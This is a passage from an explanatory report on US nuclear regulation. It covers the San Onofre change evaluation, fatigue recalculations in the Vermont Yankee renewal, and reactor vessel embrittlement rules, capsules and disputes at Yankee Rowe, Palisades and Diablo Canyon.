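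According to the NRC (2013), Edison staff repeatedly questioned the model's results and suitability during the design but ultimately accepted Mitsubishi's proposal. Mitsubishi hired outside consultants but did not rigorously evaluate all of their concerns. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design.

Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 and running it at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days. It never restarted the unit, and in June 2013 it announced that both reactors would close permanently.

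### Whether Edison needed an amendment

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC in June 2012, arguing that Edison had broken the change rule by installing the generators without a license amendment. It later pointed out that Edison had told bidders to design generators that would not need an amendment. The NRC replied that this was allowed because guidance it had endorsed lets an owner redesign a change to avoid the need for approval.

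The NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, found that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. It also found one minor violation, because Edison had switched computer programs for its stress analysis without recording that the NRC had approved the new one for that use. The petitioner's request for an order requiring an amendment was moot because the reactors had closed.

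The public record does not establish that conclusion, though it may be correct. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found at least 14 changes in analysis methods that Edison's screening had not listed. When it asked whether the screening should have included them, NRC staff said they did not have enough information to tell. Edison had also marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and evaluated only three method changes against the eighth. The NRC later decided that further work to settle these points was not warranted.

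An NRC review might have caught the flaw before the generators were installed. A former head of the responsible NRC region called them "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would have questioned a design that allowed steam to fill 95 percent of the volume in part of the generator, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent. He spoke with hindsight, and he conceded that an amendment review does not validate a design. Still, a reviewer could have noticed that 95 percent was an outlier.

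Dapas and colleagues, three senior NRC officials, concluded that the change rule had no bearing on the cause of the leak. Nobody had recognized the design error, so Edison could not have considered it in the evaluation. This reasonably explains how the error got through. If a model wrongly predicts that the tubes will stay still, even an honest evaluation based on it will find no increase in the likelihood of a leak.

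But the same officials wrote that meeting the criteria demonstrates that a change keeps the public adequately protected. That can be true only if the engineering behind the evaluation is sound, and at San Onofre it was not. The officials recommended better training and clearer guidance, and saw no need to change the rule.

### The 2026 proposal

The July 2026 package that includes the 40-year renewal term would also give owners more freedom under the change rule.

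One part would let owners use probabilistic risk assessment for the first two criteria, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. An owner could show that an increase was minimal by calculating how much the change would add to the expected frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The owner would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply, and owners could continue to rely on engineering judgment.

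In 1999 the NRC refused to let operators use risk figures to decide whether they could approve a change themselves. The change rule deals with design-basis accidents, while risk models also include more severe ones, and the agency's guidance on risk figures covered changes that its own staff would review. The NRC now argues that risk models have matured and that numbers would make decisions more consistent. San Onofre provides some support for this, because the inspector who had examined Edison's evaluation in 2009 later complained that "more than a minimal increase" was too vague and said the rule should define it with a specific value.

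A risk calculation would not have revealed the San Onofre flaw, because an analyst would have entered a higher failure rate in the model only if they already knew that the new tubes were more likely to fail.

The proposal would also let an owner adopt a new method of analysis without NRC review, if it did so under a program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification that the NRC had approved. Verification checks that a computer program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off those predictions might be. The NRC would approve a program for each method of evaluation, including the criteria that a replacement must meet, and the owner would decide whether its new method met them.

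The argument for this change is that many safety analysis reports still rely on old methods, although computers and experimental data have improved greatly. An owner who wants to use a more accurate method may have to apply for a license amendment, and the cost can discourage owners from trying. The NRC notes that the Food and Drug Administration has already issued guidance on judging the credibility of models, and that the aviation industry is developing a standard. The NRC expects the change to especially help developers of new reactor designs, who will have little operating data at first and will need to update their methods as they collect more.

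The proposal also loosens a control that the NRC called essential in 1999. Suppose the owner of the invented plant adopts a new method that gives a lower temperature, then makes a modification that uses up the gain. At present, the NRC must review the new method unless it has already approved it for that use. Under the proposal, the owner could take both steps without anyone outside the company examining the method first, provided the modification met the other criteria. The plant may have had the extra margin all along, but if the new method is too optimistic, the modification relies on margin that does not exist.

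Under an approved program, owners would still have to complete the required checks before using a method, and do more checking where the risk was greater. A company that had rigorously compared Mitsubishi's flow model with measurements might have discovered the error. But Edison was already legally required to verify the design and did not do so adequately. The new programs would depend on the same diligence from companies that can benefit when a new method gives a lower temperature.

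### What self-screening can and cannot show

A properly completed evaluation shows that the change stays within limits the NRC has accepted and uses methods it permits, provided the owner's engineering is right. Sorting changes this way is useful because most are minor and the NRC could not review them all individually. At the time of the San Onofre inquiry, American owners carried out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year.

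The result also depends on the accuracy of the safety analysis report, because the owner judges each change against it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the agency's handling of 21 recent updates to these reports. NRC staff had reviewed five within the required 90 days, and nine had waited more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the changes that owners had approved for themselves. A former NRC official recalled that staff found San Onofre's report omitted many changes made to the original steam generators over 25 years.

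NRC inspectors check a sample of changes every three years, usually after the owner has made them. Under the procedure in force in 2009, they looked at 6 to 12 full evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the owner had screened out. At a plant with one reactor, those 12 to 25 changes are about 1 or 2 percent of all the changes screened out over three years. The 2009 sample included the San Onofre evaluation. The inspector assigned to it was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the evaluation, with help from colleagues, and found no problem.

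Self-screening cannot show that the underlying calculation is right, because the owner has already accepted the calculation before screening begins. People inside Edison repeatedly questioned the flow model. An NRC reviewer might also have accepted the model, but would not have had a $680 million project that depended on the result.

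## Calculations extended to a longer service life

Unlike the change rule, license renewal reopens some of a plant's existing calculations, called time-limited aging analyses, which assumed a fixed service life. One covers embrittlement of the reactor vessel, and others cover metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated stress. Fatigue was long disputed at the Vermont Yankee plant, where the owner's second calculation passed after its first had failed.

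### Which calculations come up again

Under eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, a calculation is a time-limited aging analysis if it meets all of six conditions:

- It concerns equipment within the scope of license renewal.
- It considers the effects of aging.
- It uses an assumption about time that comes from the current license term, such as 40 years of operation.
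- The owner judged it relevant to a decision about safety.
- It supports a conclusion about whether the equipment can perform its intended functions.
- The current licensing basis contains it or refers to it.

The third condition excludes, for example, a calculation of how much a pipe will corrode between two inspections, because that interval stays the same however long the license lasts. The sixth condition, which matters more, means that an owner has to revisit only the calculations already in the plant's licensing basis. If nobody calculated the life of a part, there is no calculation to extend, though the part may still need an aging management program.

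As with the buried pipe, the owner can show that an analysis still holds, project it to the new end date, or manage the aging effect through inspection, monitoring, repair or replacement. An analysis still holds if, for example, the designers allowed for 200 startups in 40 years and the plant will have made only 160 by year 60.

A projection must be technically accurate and show that the part will last, according to the NRC's *Partial Initial Decision* (2008), a ruling on Vermont Yankee by a licensing board of three administrative judges. If the projection shows that the part won't last, the owner can still get a renewed license by managing the problem. The owner has a reason to seek a favorable projection because it removes the need to manage the problem.

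### Cumulative usage

When the water around a thick steel component suddenly changes temperature, the surface expands or contracts before the interior does, and this difference stresses the metal. Engineers call such a change in temperature or pressure a transient. Startups, shutdowns and reactor trips all cause transients, and each one uses up a little of the component's fatigue life.

To add up the damage, an engineer takes each kind of transient and divides the number of cycles the component experiences (n) by the number allowed at that level of stress (N). The sum of these fractions is the cumulative usage factor:

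U = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets the allowed numbers in a code that NRC regulations adopt. The code limits U to 1.

Suppose the designers of a nozzle, a short pipe connection on the reactor vessel, assumed 200 startups and 400 smaller temperature swings in 40 years. The code allows 1,000 startups and 4,000 of the smaller swings. The usage at 40 years is 200/1,000 + 400/4,000, or 0.30. If both continue at the same rate, it will be 0.45 at 60 years and 0.60 at 80.

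These figures assume that the steel is in air. Reactor water shortens fatigue life, so the engineer multiplies the usage by a water factor, here 2.5, which puts the result at 60 years over the limit. But if the plant's records show that it has had only half the transients the designers assumed, and that rate continues, the nozzle passes at both 60 and 80 years.

| Invented nozzle | 40 years | 60 years | 80 years |
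|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cycles, in air | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Assumed cycles, in water | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.50 |
| Half the assumed cycles, in water | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The last row is valid only if transients remain that infrequent, so the owner has to keep counting them. If they returned to the originally assumed rate after year 40, the usage would pass 1 in about year 73, seven years before the end of an 80-year license.

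A component whose usage reaches the limit of 1 still has a good deal of margin before it breaks, at least if the tests behind the limit are a fair guide to real components. An NRC engineer testified in the Vermont Yankee case that, under one of the methods in use, a usage of 1 means a 1 to 5 percent probability of a crack 3 millimeters deep.

### The tests behind the water factor

In a fatigue test, a machine repeatedly stretches and squeezes a small metal bar until it cracks. The tests behind the ASME code used polished bars in air at room temperature. The code divides the number of cycles the bars lasted by 20 to get the number it allows, so if the bars lasted 20,000 cycles, it would allow 1,000. The factor of 20 covers scatter in the data, differences between batches of steel, the larger size and rougher surface of real components, and the order in which loads occur, but it does not cover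 the effects of hot reactor water.

Researchers in the United States and Japan later tested steel bars in hot water that simulated reactor conditions, and found that the steel could crack much sooner than in air. Argonne National Laboratory summarized the results for the NRC in two reports in the late 1990s and, with more data, in the 2007 report *Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (LWR stands for light-water reactor). The water factor is the steel's life in air divided by its life in reactor water. If the steel lasted 5,000 cycles in air and 2,000 in reactor water, the factor would be 2.5.

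The factor varies with the type of steel, the temperature, the oxygen dissolved in the water, and the size and speed of the strain. Slow straining in water generally does more harm than fast. More oxygen shortens the life of carbon and low-alloy steels but lengthens that of stainless steel, so no single water chemistry is the worst case for a whole plant. The 2007 report gives factors as high as 12 for stainless steel and 17 for carbon steel.

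The polished bars used in fatigue tests differ greatly from a nozzle that has spent decades in a reactor. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer who testified against Vermont Yankee's renewal, said that the scatter in fatigue studies often exceeds a factor of ten. He also expected many of the plant's components to have corroded, with pits and ridges where cracks could start. The ASME code includes a factor of 4 for surface finish, while the 2007 report uses between 2 and 3.5, so specialists disagree even on this part of the allowance. Size has opposing effects, since a large component has more surface where a crack could start, but a 3-millimeter crack that goes a long way through a slim test bar is shallow in a thick nozzle wall.

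Argonne concluded in 2007 that the factor of 20 was at least 1.7 times larger than necessary, and proposed new curves that allow more cycles in air. This partly offset the reduction in calculated fatigue life that the newer research had made for the effect of water. *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (Chopra and Stevens, 2018) updated the method again with more laboratory data.

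In December 1999, NRC staff decided that renewal applicants should account for how reactor coolant water shortens the fatigue life of metal components. This departs from the first principle of renewal, because the effect is present from the start of operation and the original calculations had ignored it. The staff asked for the change because fatigue problems become more likely after year 40.

### The Vermont Yankee recalculation

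Entergy, the owner of Vermont Yankee, applied in January 2006 to run the plant until 2032. Its application gave the fatigue usage, including the effect of water, at nine critical locations, and seven were over 1. Entergy said it would refine the calculations, manage fatigue at those seven locations, or repair or replace them. The New England Coalition, an environmental group, objected that this was only a "plan to develop a plan."

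In August 2007 Entergy produced new calculations, and all nine locations were now below 1. The first set had used generic usage values from an earlier study. The new set used the plant's own data, but for three nozzles it also used a shortcut common in the industry.

Stress at a point in metal has six components, three that pull or push and three that shear. The ASME code requires analysts to consider all six. Entergy's contractor assumed that the shear stresses were negligible and used only one component in the calculation. This simplification can work for a plain pipe under even loading, but it may fail where the shape of the metal changes abruptly, or where hot and cold water lie in layers and heat one side more than the other.

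NRC staff rejected the shortcut, and Entergy agreed to redo the calculation for one of the three nozzles, the feedwater nozzle, using all six stress components. Entergy also changed the water factor, which hid the effect of the better stress calculation, so the staff had it run the calculation again with the old factor. The usage rose 40 percent, from 0.639 to 0.893. It was still below the limit of 1, but the margin had shrunk by about 70 percent, from 0.361 to 0.107.

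At the hearing in July 2008, the Coalition relied on Hopenfeld, who had spent 18 years at the NRC. He raised eight main objections to the calculations, and the board rejected seven. One rejected objection was that Entergy had assumed too few transients, given the plant's age and a recent power uprate. But the plant had gone through about 93 startups and shutdowns in 35 years, a rate that would give about 160 in 60 years, and Entergy had assumed 300. Entergy had also treated every past transient as if it had happened at the higher power.

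Hopenfeld calculated a usage factor of 12.75 for the feedwater nozzle. He had combined the generic usage values with the most severe water factors in the 2007 report, without showing that such conditions existed at the plant. The board called his figures unsound, partly because they implied that the limit had been passed within five years of startup, which it thought had obviously not happened. The objection to his inputs was enough to reject his figures, but the argument about the first five years is weak. Nobody can observe a usage factor, and the board had itself noted that a component does not necessarily fail when its usage reaches 1.

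The board agreed with Hopenfeld and the NRC staff on the eighth objection, which concerned the stress shortcut. Entergy argued that the feedwater nozzle was the worst case, so its result of 0.893 also covered the core spray and recirculation outlet nozzles. The board was not persuaded because, if the shortcut had understated one nozzle's usage by so much, nobody could be sure how far it had understated the others.

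### Whether the calculation could wait

The NRC staff also wanted Entergy to redo the calculations for the other two nozzles, but they were willing to renew the license first. Entergy would have had to submit the new calculations at least two years before the extra years of operation began. Six months before proposing this, the staff had told Entergy that they would not accept a promise to submit calculations after renewal.

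The board would not accept a promise to calculate later either. It read the rule as requiring the owner either to show by calculation that fatigue would stay within the limit or to present an adequate program for managing it, and the promise did neither. The calculation for each nozzle would take about nine person-weeks and involve many technical judgments, which the Coalition would have had no right to challenge once the license had been issued.

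Shortly before the hearing, Entergy and the staff had also argued from the sixth condition in the definition. They said that the plant's licensing basis had never included the water factor, so a calculation that used it was not a time-limited aging analysis and could wait. The board answered that a licensing basis changes over the life of a plant. In any case, the faulty part was the stress calculation, which everyone agreed was a time-limited aging analysis.

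Earlier industry guidance gave plant owners more flexibility. In *Industry Guideline for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 54*, Walters (2000) sent the NRC the Nuclear Energy Institute's advice on aging questions that the agency had not yet settled for all plants. Under this advice, an owner could show that the plant would meet its licensing basis until some later date and describe the feasible remedies without choosing one. The owner would still have had to justify the interim period before renewal.

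Entergy submitted its new calculations for the two nozzles in March 2009. The Coalition challenged them, and the board denied the challenge in July, according to the NRC. The NRC's commissioners ruled on appeals in July 2010 (order cited in NRC, 2011). They sent the case back to the board only to let the Coalition revise its original challenge to Entergy's plan for managing fatigue.

### Removing conservative assumptions

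To a critic, the owner seems to have recalculated until it got the answer it wanted. Seven locations failed in the earlier calculations and none failed in the new ones a year and a half later, although the steel had not changed. The Coalition argued that the new calculations were unrealistically optimistic.

Many conservative assumptions are placeholders for missing data. Designers in the 1960s did not know how often a plant would shut down, so they had to pick a safely high number, but an analyst with 35 years of records does not need to guess. Similarly, the 2007 report suggests assuming 0.4 parts per million of oxygen in the water for carbon and low-alloy steels if a plant has no measurements. It would be odd to insist on that figure for Entergy, which had 13 years of daily measurements from its feedwater line and used their average plus one standard deviation, 0.05 parts per million.

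That reply defends the plant-specific usage values and the oxygen data well, but it does not cover the stress shortcut, which did not replace a placeholder and introduced an optimistic assumption. All of these choices could lower the result, and a reader who saw only the final figures could not have told them apart. The staff measured the shortcut's effect by insisting on a comparison in which only the shortcut changed.

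An assumption used in place of plant data can also offset unrelated errors. If a designer assumes twice as many transients as the plant will have, the surplus also covers a factor for the effect of reactor water that is too low. In 2007 the NRC staff chose not to apply the newer fatigue research to existing reactors, citing "conservatism in quantifying other plant-related variables." But owners refine those variables when they redo a calculation, so the staff was relying on margin that owners may already have used up. The choice probably did little harm, because the older methods generally give higher fatigue usage than the 2007 method.

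Hopenfeld wanted Entergy to estimate the possible error in each input, and said nobody could call the result conservative without those estimates. Gary Stevens, who supervised the calculations for Entergy and later co-wrote the 2018 report, replied that an error band was unnecessary because the calculations used inputs chosen to give high stresses. He conceded under questioning that not every value was a worst case. The NRC board ruled, in one sentence, that the lack of an error analysis did not make the calculations inadequate.

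Hopenfeld had the stronger argument in principle. Usage would exceed the limit if the true value were 12 percent higher than 0.893, and a single change of method had just moved the result by 40 percent. But Entergy had assumed nearly twice as many startups as the plant's record suggested, so the true usage was probably below 0.893. An error analysis would have let the board estimate that probability.

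### What recalculation can and cannot show

A sound recalculation can show that a component will stay within the code's fatigue limit, provided that the plant has only the transients the analyst listed, and that they are no more numerous or severe than assumed. Counting transients checks the assumed numbers but not the stress calculation, and it may miss a source of stress that nobody thought to list.

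In the 1970s, feedwater nozzles at several boiling-water reactors unexpectedly cracked from fatigue, long before the end of a 40-year life, because the steel lining and the metal underneath responded differently to heat. At Vermont Yankee, inspectors found eight cracks and ground them out. Later ultrasonic inspections found no more in the 20 years before the hearing, which is reassuring evidence that a recalculation could not provide. But the inspections detect only cracks at least about 3/16 of an inch (4.8 millimeters) deep, so they could miss the 3-millimeter crack that limiting fatigue usage to 1 is meant to make unlikely.

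Entergy promised to keep counting transients during the extra 20 years. If the count seemed likely to exceed the number assumed in the analysis, it could inspect the affected locations under an NRC-approved program, repair or replace them before the usage passed 1, or refine the calculation again without examining the metal.

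## Test specimens and laboratory aging of materials

The fatigue limits are based on tests of metal bars that had never been inside a power reactor. Plant owners have more direct evidence about embrittlement of the reactor vessel, because they keep samples of vessel steel in the reactor and periodically remove some to break them in tests.

The vessel gets this attention because it has no backup. Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* that a catastrophic vessel failure would exceed what the emergency cooling system is required to handle. Their report, written for the NRC, is also the fullest account of the problems with the current rules on embrittlement.

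### How neutrons make steel brittle

Fast neutrons from the core knock atoms in the vessel wall out of place. Many settle back, but some leave lasting gaps and clusters, and the disturbance lets copper impurities gather into tiny clumps. Steel bends when layers of atoms slide past one another. The damage obstructs this sliding, so under stress the steel becomes more likely to crack than to stretch.

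Vessel steel changes from tough to brittle as it cools. Its reference temperature indicates where this change happens, and a higher one means the steel must be warmer to resist cracking. Neutron exposure raises this temperature. A vessel normally runs at around 550°F, so even badly embrittled steel is tough while the plant is making power. The danger is pressurized thermal shock, in which the vessel wall cools quickly while the water inside is under high pressure.

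If a valve on the cooling system sticks open, the pressure falls and the emergency system injects cold water, which chills the inside of the vessel wall. The chilled surface would shrink, but the hot metal behind it keeps it stretched. If the valve then closes, the pressure climbs again and stretches the wall further. A small flaw near the inner surface could then grow right through brittle steel. The NRC's *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (2010) lists pipe breaks and valves that stick open and later reclose among the most important events of this kind. Boiling-water reactors are not susceptible to them.

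The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* sets the screening limit on the reference temperature at 270°F for plates, forgings and axial welds (those that run up and down the vessel), and at 300°F for welds that run around it. An owner who expects a vessel to exceed its limit before the license ends must first take any practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the wall, such as rearranging the fuel. If that isn't enough, the owner can submit a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel is expected to exceed the limit, or anneal the vessel by heating it to undo some of the damage.

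### Surveillance capsules

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reactor Vessel Material Surveillance Program Requirements* set up the sample program. Before a plant starts up, its builders seal small bars of the vessel's plate and weld steel in metal capsules and hang them between the core and the vessel wall. Because the capsules are closer to the core, they receive neutrons faster than the wall does. If a capsule receives them three times as fast, its samples reach the wall's 60-year dose in 20 years.

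When the owner withdraws a capsule, a laboratory breaks the bars in an impact test. A heavy pendulum swings into a notched bar, and the height it reaches afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. Tough steel absorbs much more than brittle steel. The laboratory repeats the test at different temperatures to find the one at which a bar absorbs 30 foot-pounds. The difference between that temperature and the same measurement for unirradiated steel is the shift caused by radiation.

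The results count as credible only if they pass several checks. The samples must come from the steel most likely to limit the vessel's life, and their temperature in the reactor must have been within 25°F of the vessel wall temperature. If the owner has tested two or more capsules, the measured shifts must also lie close to a smooth curve, normally within 28°F for welds and 17°F for plates and forgings.

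### The formula for vessel steel

Most reactors have tested only a few capsules, so owners also need a formula that relates the shift to the neutron dose. The one in general use comes from the NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2:

adjusted reference temperature = initial value + CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f) + margin term

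Here f is the fluence, the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimeter, in units of 10¹⁹. CF is the chemistry factor, which the owner looks up from the steel's copper and nickel content. More copper generally means a larger factor. The margin term allows for uncertainty and equals twice the combined standard deviation of the initial value and the shift. The calculated value includes this term, which is separate from the margin between that value and the limit.

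A hypothetical axial weld has an initial value of 0°F, a margin term of 56°F and a chemistry factor of 150°F, which is close to that of a weld with about 0.16 percent copper and 0.6 percent nickel. Without an uprate, its fluence reaches 2 in year 40 and 4 in year 80. If an uprate raises the neutron flux by 15 percent for the second 40 years, the fluence in year 80 is 4.3.

| Invented axial weld | Fluence (10¹⁹) | Shift | Adjusted reference temperature |
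|---|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 2.0 | 178°F | 234°F |
| Year 80 | 4.0 | 203°F | 259°F |
| Year 80, with uprate | 4.3 | 206°F | 262°F |

The weld's reference temperature stays under 270°F in every case. It rises by 178°F in the first 40 years but only 25°F in the next 40, because the curve flattens as the dose grows. The case for running this vessel to year 80 therefore depends heavily on whether the rise slows as the curve predicts.

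Credible capsule results let the owner fit the curve to the plant's own steel. They can also halve the uncertainty allowed for the shift, so a lower reference temperature does not necessarily mean tougher steel. Suppose the owner of the invented weld tests capsules at fluences of 0.5 and 1, where the formula predicts shifts of 121°F and 150°F, and measures 130°F and 165°F. The weld is embrittling faster than predicted, and the best-fitting chemistry factor rises to about 163°F. But the margin term falls from 56°F to 28°F, so the reference temperature for year 80 drops from 259°F to 250°F. The smaller margin is proper because the owner now knows more about the weld.

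### Yankee Rowe

Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, was supposed to be the first pressurized-water reactor to renew its license. It closed instead because its owner, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, could not show what condition the reactor vessel was in.

The NRC later explained that the vessel dated from 1959, but the engineering code did not require the test that establishes an initial reference temperature until 1972. The first term in the formula was therefore missing. The effects of the steel's nickel content, coarse grain and temperature during irradiation were also uncertain. The NRC staff accepted that the true reference temperature might be well above the screening limit, but after also considering how unlikely a severe cooling event was, they concluded that the plant could run until about February 1992.

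On July 8, 1991, the NRC told a worried member of the public that the vessel still provided adequate protection. Less than three months later, its staff were ready to recommend a shutdown because of the uncertainties, and the owner shut the plant down on October 1, before the commissioners could meet (NRC, 1991). The steel cannot have changed much in that time, so the reversal must have come mainly from a different view of how much uncertainty was acceptable.

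Yankee Atomic first planned a program of inspection, sampling and irradiation tests. EBSCO's *Yankee Rowe Nuclear Plant Is Shut Down* puts the cost of the required tests and repairs at nearly $23 million, for a plant that produced less than a fifth of the power of a typical modern reactor. It is unclear whether the tests would have been enough. Reviewers writing for the NRC doubted that anything Yankee Atomic could do in one fuel cycle would change their view of the effects of nickel and temperature, and they preferred pessimistic values to best estimates from limited new data. Yankee Atomic closed the plant permanently in February 1992, for what it describes as economic reasons.

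Yankee Rowe closed because its owner had to prove that the reactor vessel was safe, and that proof was too expensive, or perhaps impossible, to obtain, although nobody had shown that the vessel was unsafe. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*, the owner of Monticello, the lead boiling-water plant, then put its renewal effort on hold.

### The alternative limits

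By 2010 several vessels were approaching the screening limits, and the NRC expected others to exceed them during their first renewed term. The agency had concluded that the limits were stricter than necessary, because a crack was much less likely to go through the wall than earlier studies had estimated. It introduced an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a, which owners may apply to use.

The new limits come from a risk calculation. Analysts modeled three plants in detail to find the reference temperatures at which severe cooling would send a crack through the wall no more than once in a million years of reactor operation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* sets the limit for plates in a vessel up to 9.5 inches thick at 356°F, compared with 270°F under the older rule. The limit for axial welds is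 almost unchanged at 269°F, but the alternative method has no margin term because the risk calculation already allows for uncertainty. If the method's own embrittlement formula also gave the invented weld a shift of 203°F, the weld would be 66°F below its limit in year 80 instead of 11°F.

In exchange, the owner must use ultrasonic inspections to show that the vessel has no more or larger flaws than the risk calculation assumed. Flaws as small as a tenth of an inch can matter if they are near the inner surface. If the inspections find more or larger flaws than assumed, the owner must show by a separate analysis that the risk is still below one in a million per year.

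The owner must also compare any capsule results with the formula, using three statistical tests if there are at least three data points. The NRC added one of these tests to detect steel that embrittles faster than predicted at high doses. With only three data points, however, the test has almost no power to detect such steel, because the upward trend in the prediction errors must be nearly 32 times its standard error before the steel fails the test. With eight data points, the trend must be about 3 times its standard error.

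The NRC approved the alternative in 2015 for Palisades, a Michigan plant whose vessel would otherwise have reached its limit in 2017. Opponents complained that the agency was relaxing a limit just as a plant was about to reach it. The timing makes the complaint understandable, but the owner had to supply evidence about flaws, which the older rule did not require.

### Where the 1988 formula goes wrong

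The NRC expected to update the 1988 formula as more data arrived, and newer data show that it underestimates embrittlement at high fluence. Rudland and colleagues report that the error begins at about 3 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter and becomes statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹. Within 80 years of operation, 60 percent of American pressurized-water reactors should exceed the lower fluence and 25 percent the higher one. Within 100 years, which the NRC's proposed 40-year renewals could allow, half would exceed the higher one.

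The evidence is good for plates and forgings, where American and foreign measurements agree, but welds have too few high-fluence measurements to support a conclusion. The formula is also less precise than its margin term implies. About 19 percent of the measurements are more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with an expected rate of about 5 percent.

To find out how much this matters, the NRC staff recalculated reference temperatures for 21 reactors, most of them with high projected fluence, using a newer formula from ASTM International, a standards organization. For the steel that limits each vessel, the largest increases were about 60°F for plates and forgings and 40°F for welds. An increase of 40°F would bring the invented weld to 299°F, well over its limit. But the newer formula lowers the result for many welds with a fluence below 4 × 10¹⁹, so it could either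 raise or lower this weld's reference temperature.

The staff then used the newer formula to estimate the risk from severe cooling after 80 years. For every reactor in the sample, a crack would go through the wall less than once in 10 million years. This is reassuring about the fleet, though the estimates depend on the formula used. For one reactor, the 1988 formula gave a risk more than 300 times as high as the newer one.

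Ordinary cooldowns were the greater concern. Each plant limits how much pressure the vessel may be under at a given temperature, and an owner who underestimates embrittlement will set these limits too loosely. The staff modeled a pressurized-water reactor cooling as fast as its limits allow, with a flaw a quarter of the way through the vessel wall. The chance of failure exceeded one in a million once the formula was wrong by 20°F. Real plants rarely follow the limits so closely, and few if any vessels have such a flaw. Most of the actual cooldowns the staff modeled gave a lower chance of failure. The report found no evidence that any plant exceeds the risk limit of one in a million per year, but it warned that the risk could differ between plants by several orders of magnitude.

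### Capsules that stay in the reactor

An owner can check whether the formula fits a particular vessel by testing another capsule. Many owners have postponed this test, as the rules allow.

The governing standard dates from 1982, when nobody was planning to run plants for 60 or 80 years. It allows the last capsule to stay in the reactor until it has received one to two times the dose that the vessel wall will have received by the end of the plant's life. In recent reviews, "end of life" has meant the end of the current license, so each renewal lets the owner postpone the capsule's removal. The standard also permits the owner to store the last capsule without testing it. Under a 1997 policy, NRC staff reviewing a schedule change check only that it conforms to the standard.

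At one plant in the staff report, a capsule meant to cover 40 years now has to cover 80, and the highest-dose results represent only about 25 years of operation. If the early results happen to match the formula and there are no later results, an owner could underestimate the shift by as much as 180°F.

Owners have a reasonable argument for waiting to test a capsule. A plant has a limited number of them, and testing one at the 40-year dose can reveal little about year 80. The NRC's own guidance for second renewals asks for a capsule with at least the 80-year dose. But a single test near the end leaves an owner little time to act on a bad result, and it cannot be used to check the decades before it.

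The NRC has been slow to fix either problem. A draft third revision of the 1988 guide existed by December 2007, when Was's *Review of Technical Basis for Revision of Regulatory Guide 1.99* (2007) was dated, but the second revision was still the latest in 2022. In March 2022, the staff asked the commissioners for permission to correct the formula for high-fluence vessels and require more capsule tests. The commissioners cast their votes between April 2024 and July 2025, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025). They agreed to the plan and told the staff to explore whether AI could help analyze the existing data, as a supplement to new samples. In June 2026, Poehler reported in *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* that the new rule still had no schedule.

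An industry program that is irradiating samples to high doses should supply 27 more measurements, but not until after 2028.

### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

The dispute over postponed capsules has been most intense at Diablo Canyon in California, where Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) repeatedly put off removing Capsule B from Unit 1. Some of its attempts to remove the capsule failed.

Macdonald (2024), in *Declaration of Digby Macdonald, Ph.D*, argued on behalf of three advocacy groups that PG&E's renewal application lacked an adequate plan for monitoring the vessel because it continued the existing surveillance program. Mothers for Peace (2025), one of the three groups, quotes a federal appeals court as sharing its "concerns about the public health and safety implications" of the delays. The judges noted that PG&E had not tested a capsule from Unit 1 for about two decades, and that the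 last credible results were even older.

On the other side, a former NRC engineer working as a consultant concluded that the vessel should not become too brittle during the state's proposed five-year extension, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-NRC engineer tells Calif. State government Diablo Canyon Unit 1 is safe* (2024). The vessel has also received a fairly low dose. NRC figures put the fluence after 40 years at about 1.26 × 10¹⁹ for Unit 1 and 1.40 × 10¹⁹ for Unit 2. At the same rate, both would be at or below about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ after 60 years, short of the range where the 1988 formula becomes inaccurate. The main uncertainty was whether the steel in Unit 1 behaves as the formula predicts, which only a test could determine.

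PG&E finally withdrew the capsule in April 2025. PG&E's *Testing Results Further Support Diablo Canyon Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes the results as further evidence that the plant can run safely through 2045. The NRC received the technical report in June 2026 and expected to finish reviewing it by October 1. KCBX's *Safety committee reviews embrittlement data from Diablo Canyon* (2026) reported that a safety committee went over the data later that month.

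If PG&E's account of the results is right, the critics' fears about the steel were mistaken. Their complaint about the order of events is stronger. The NRC (2026) announced the renewal of both licenses on April 2, two months before it received the report. In the Vermont Yankee case, a licensing board had refused to let the owner finish its fatigue calculations after renewal. Diablo Canyon differs because the NRC already had a prediction for the vessel, and the capsule was a check on it. Still, the samples had been out of the reactor for a year, and waiting two more months would have done little harm.

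### Bolts, concrete and cables

Most other aging materials have no capsules, so owners rely on inspections and on laboratory tests that speed up aging.

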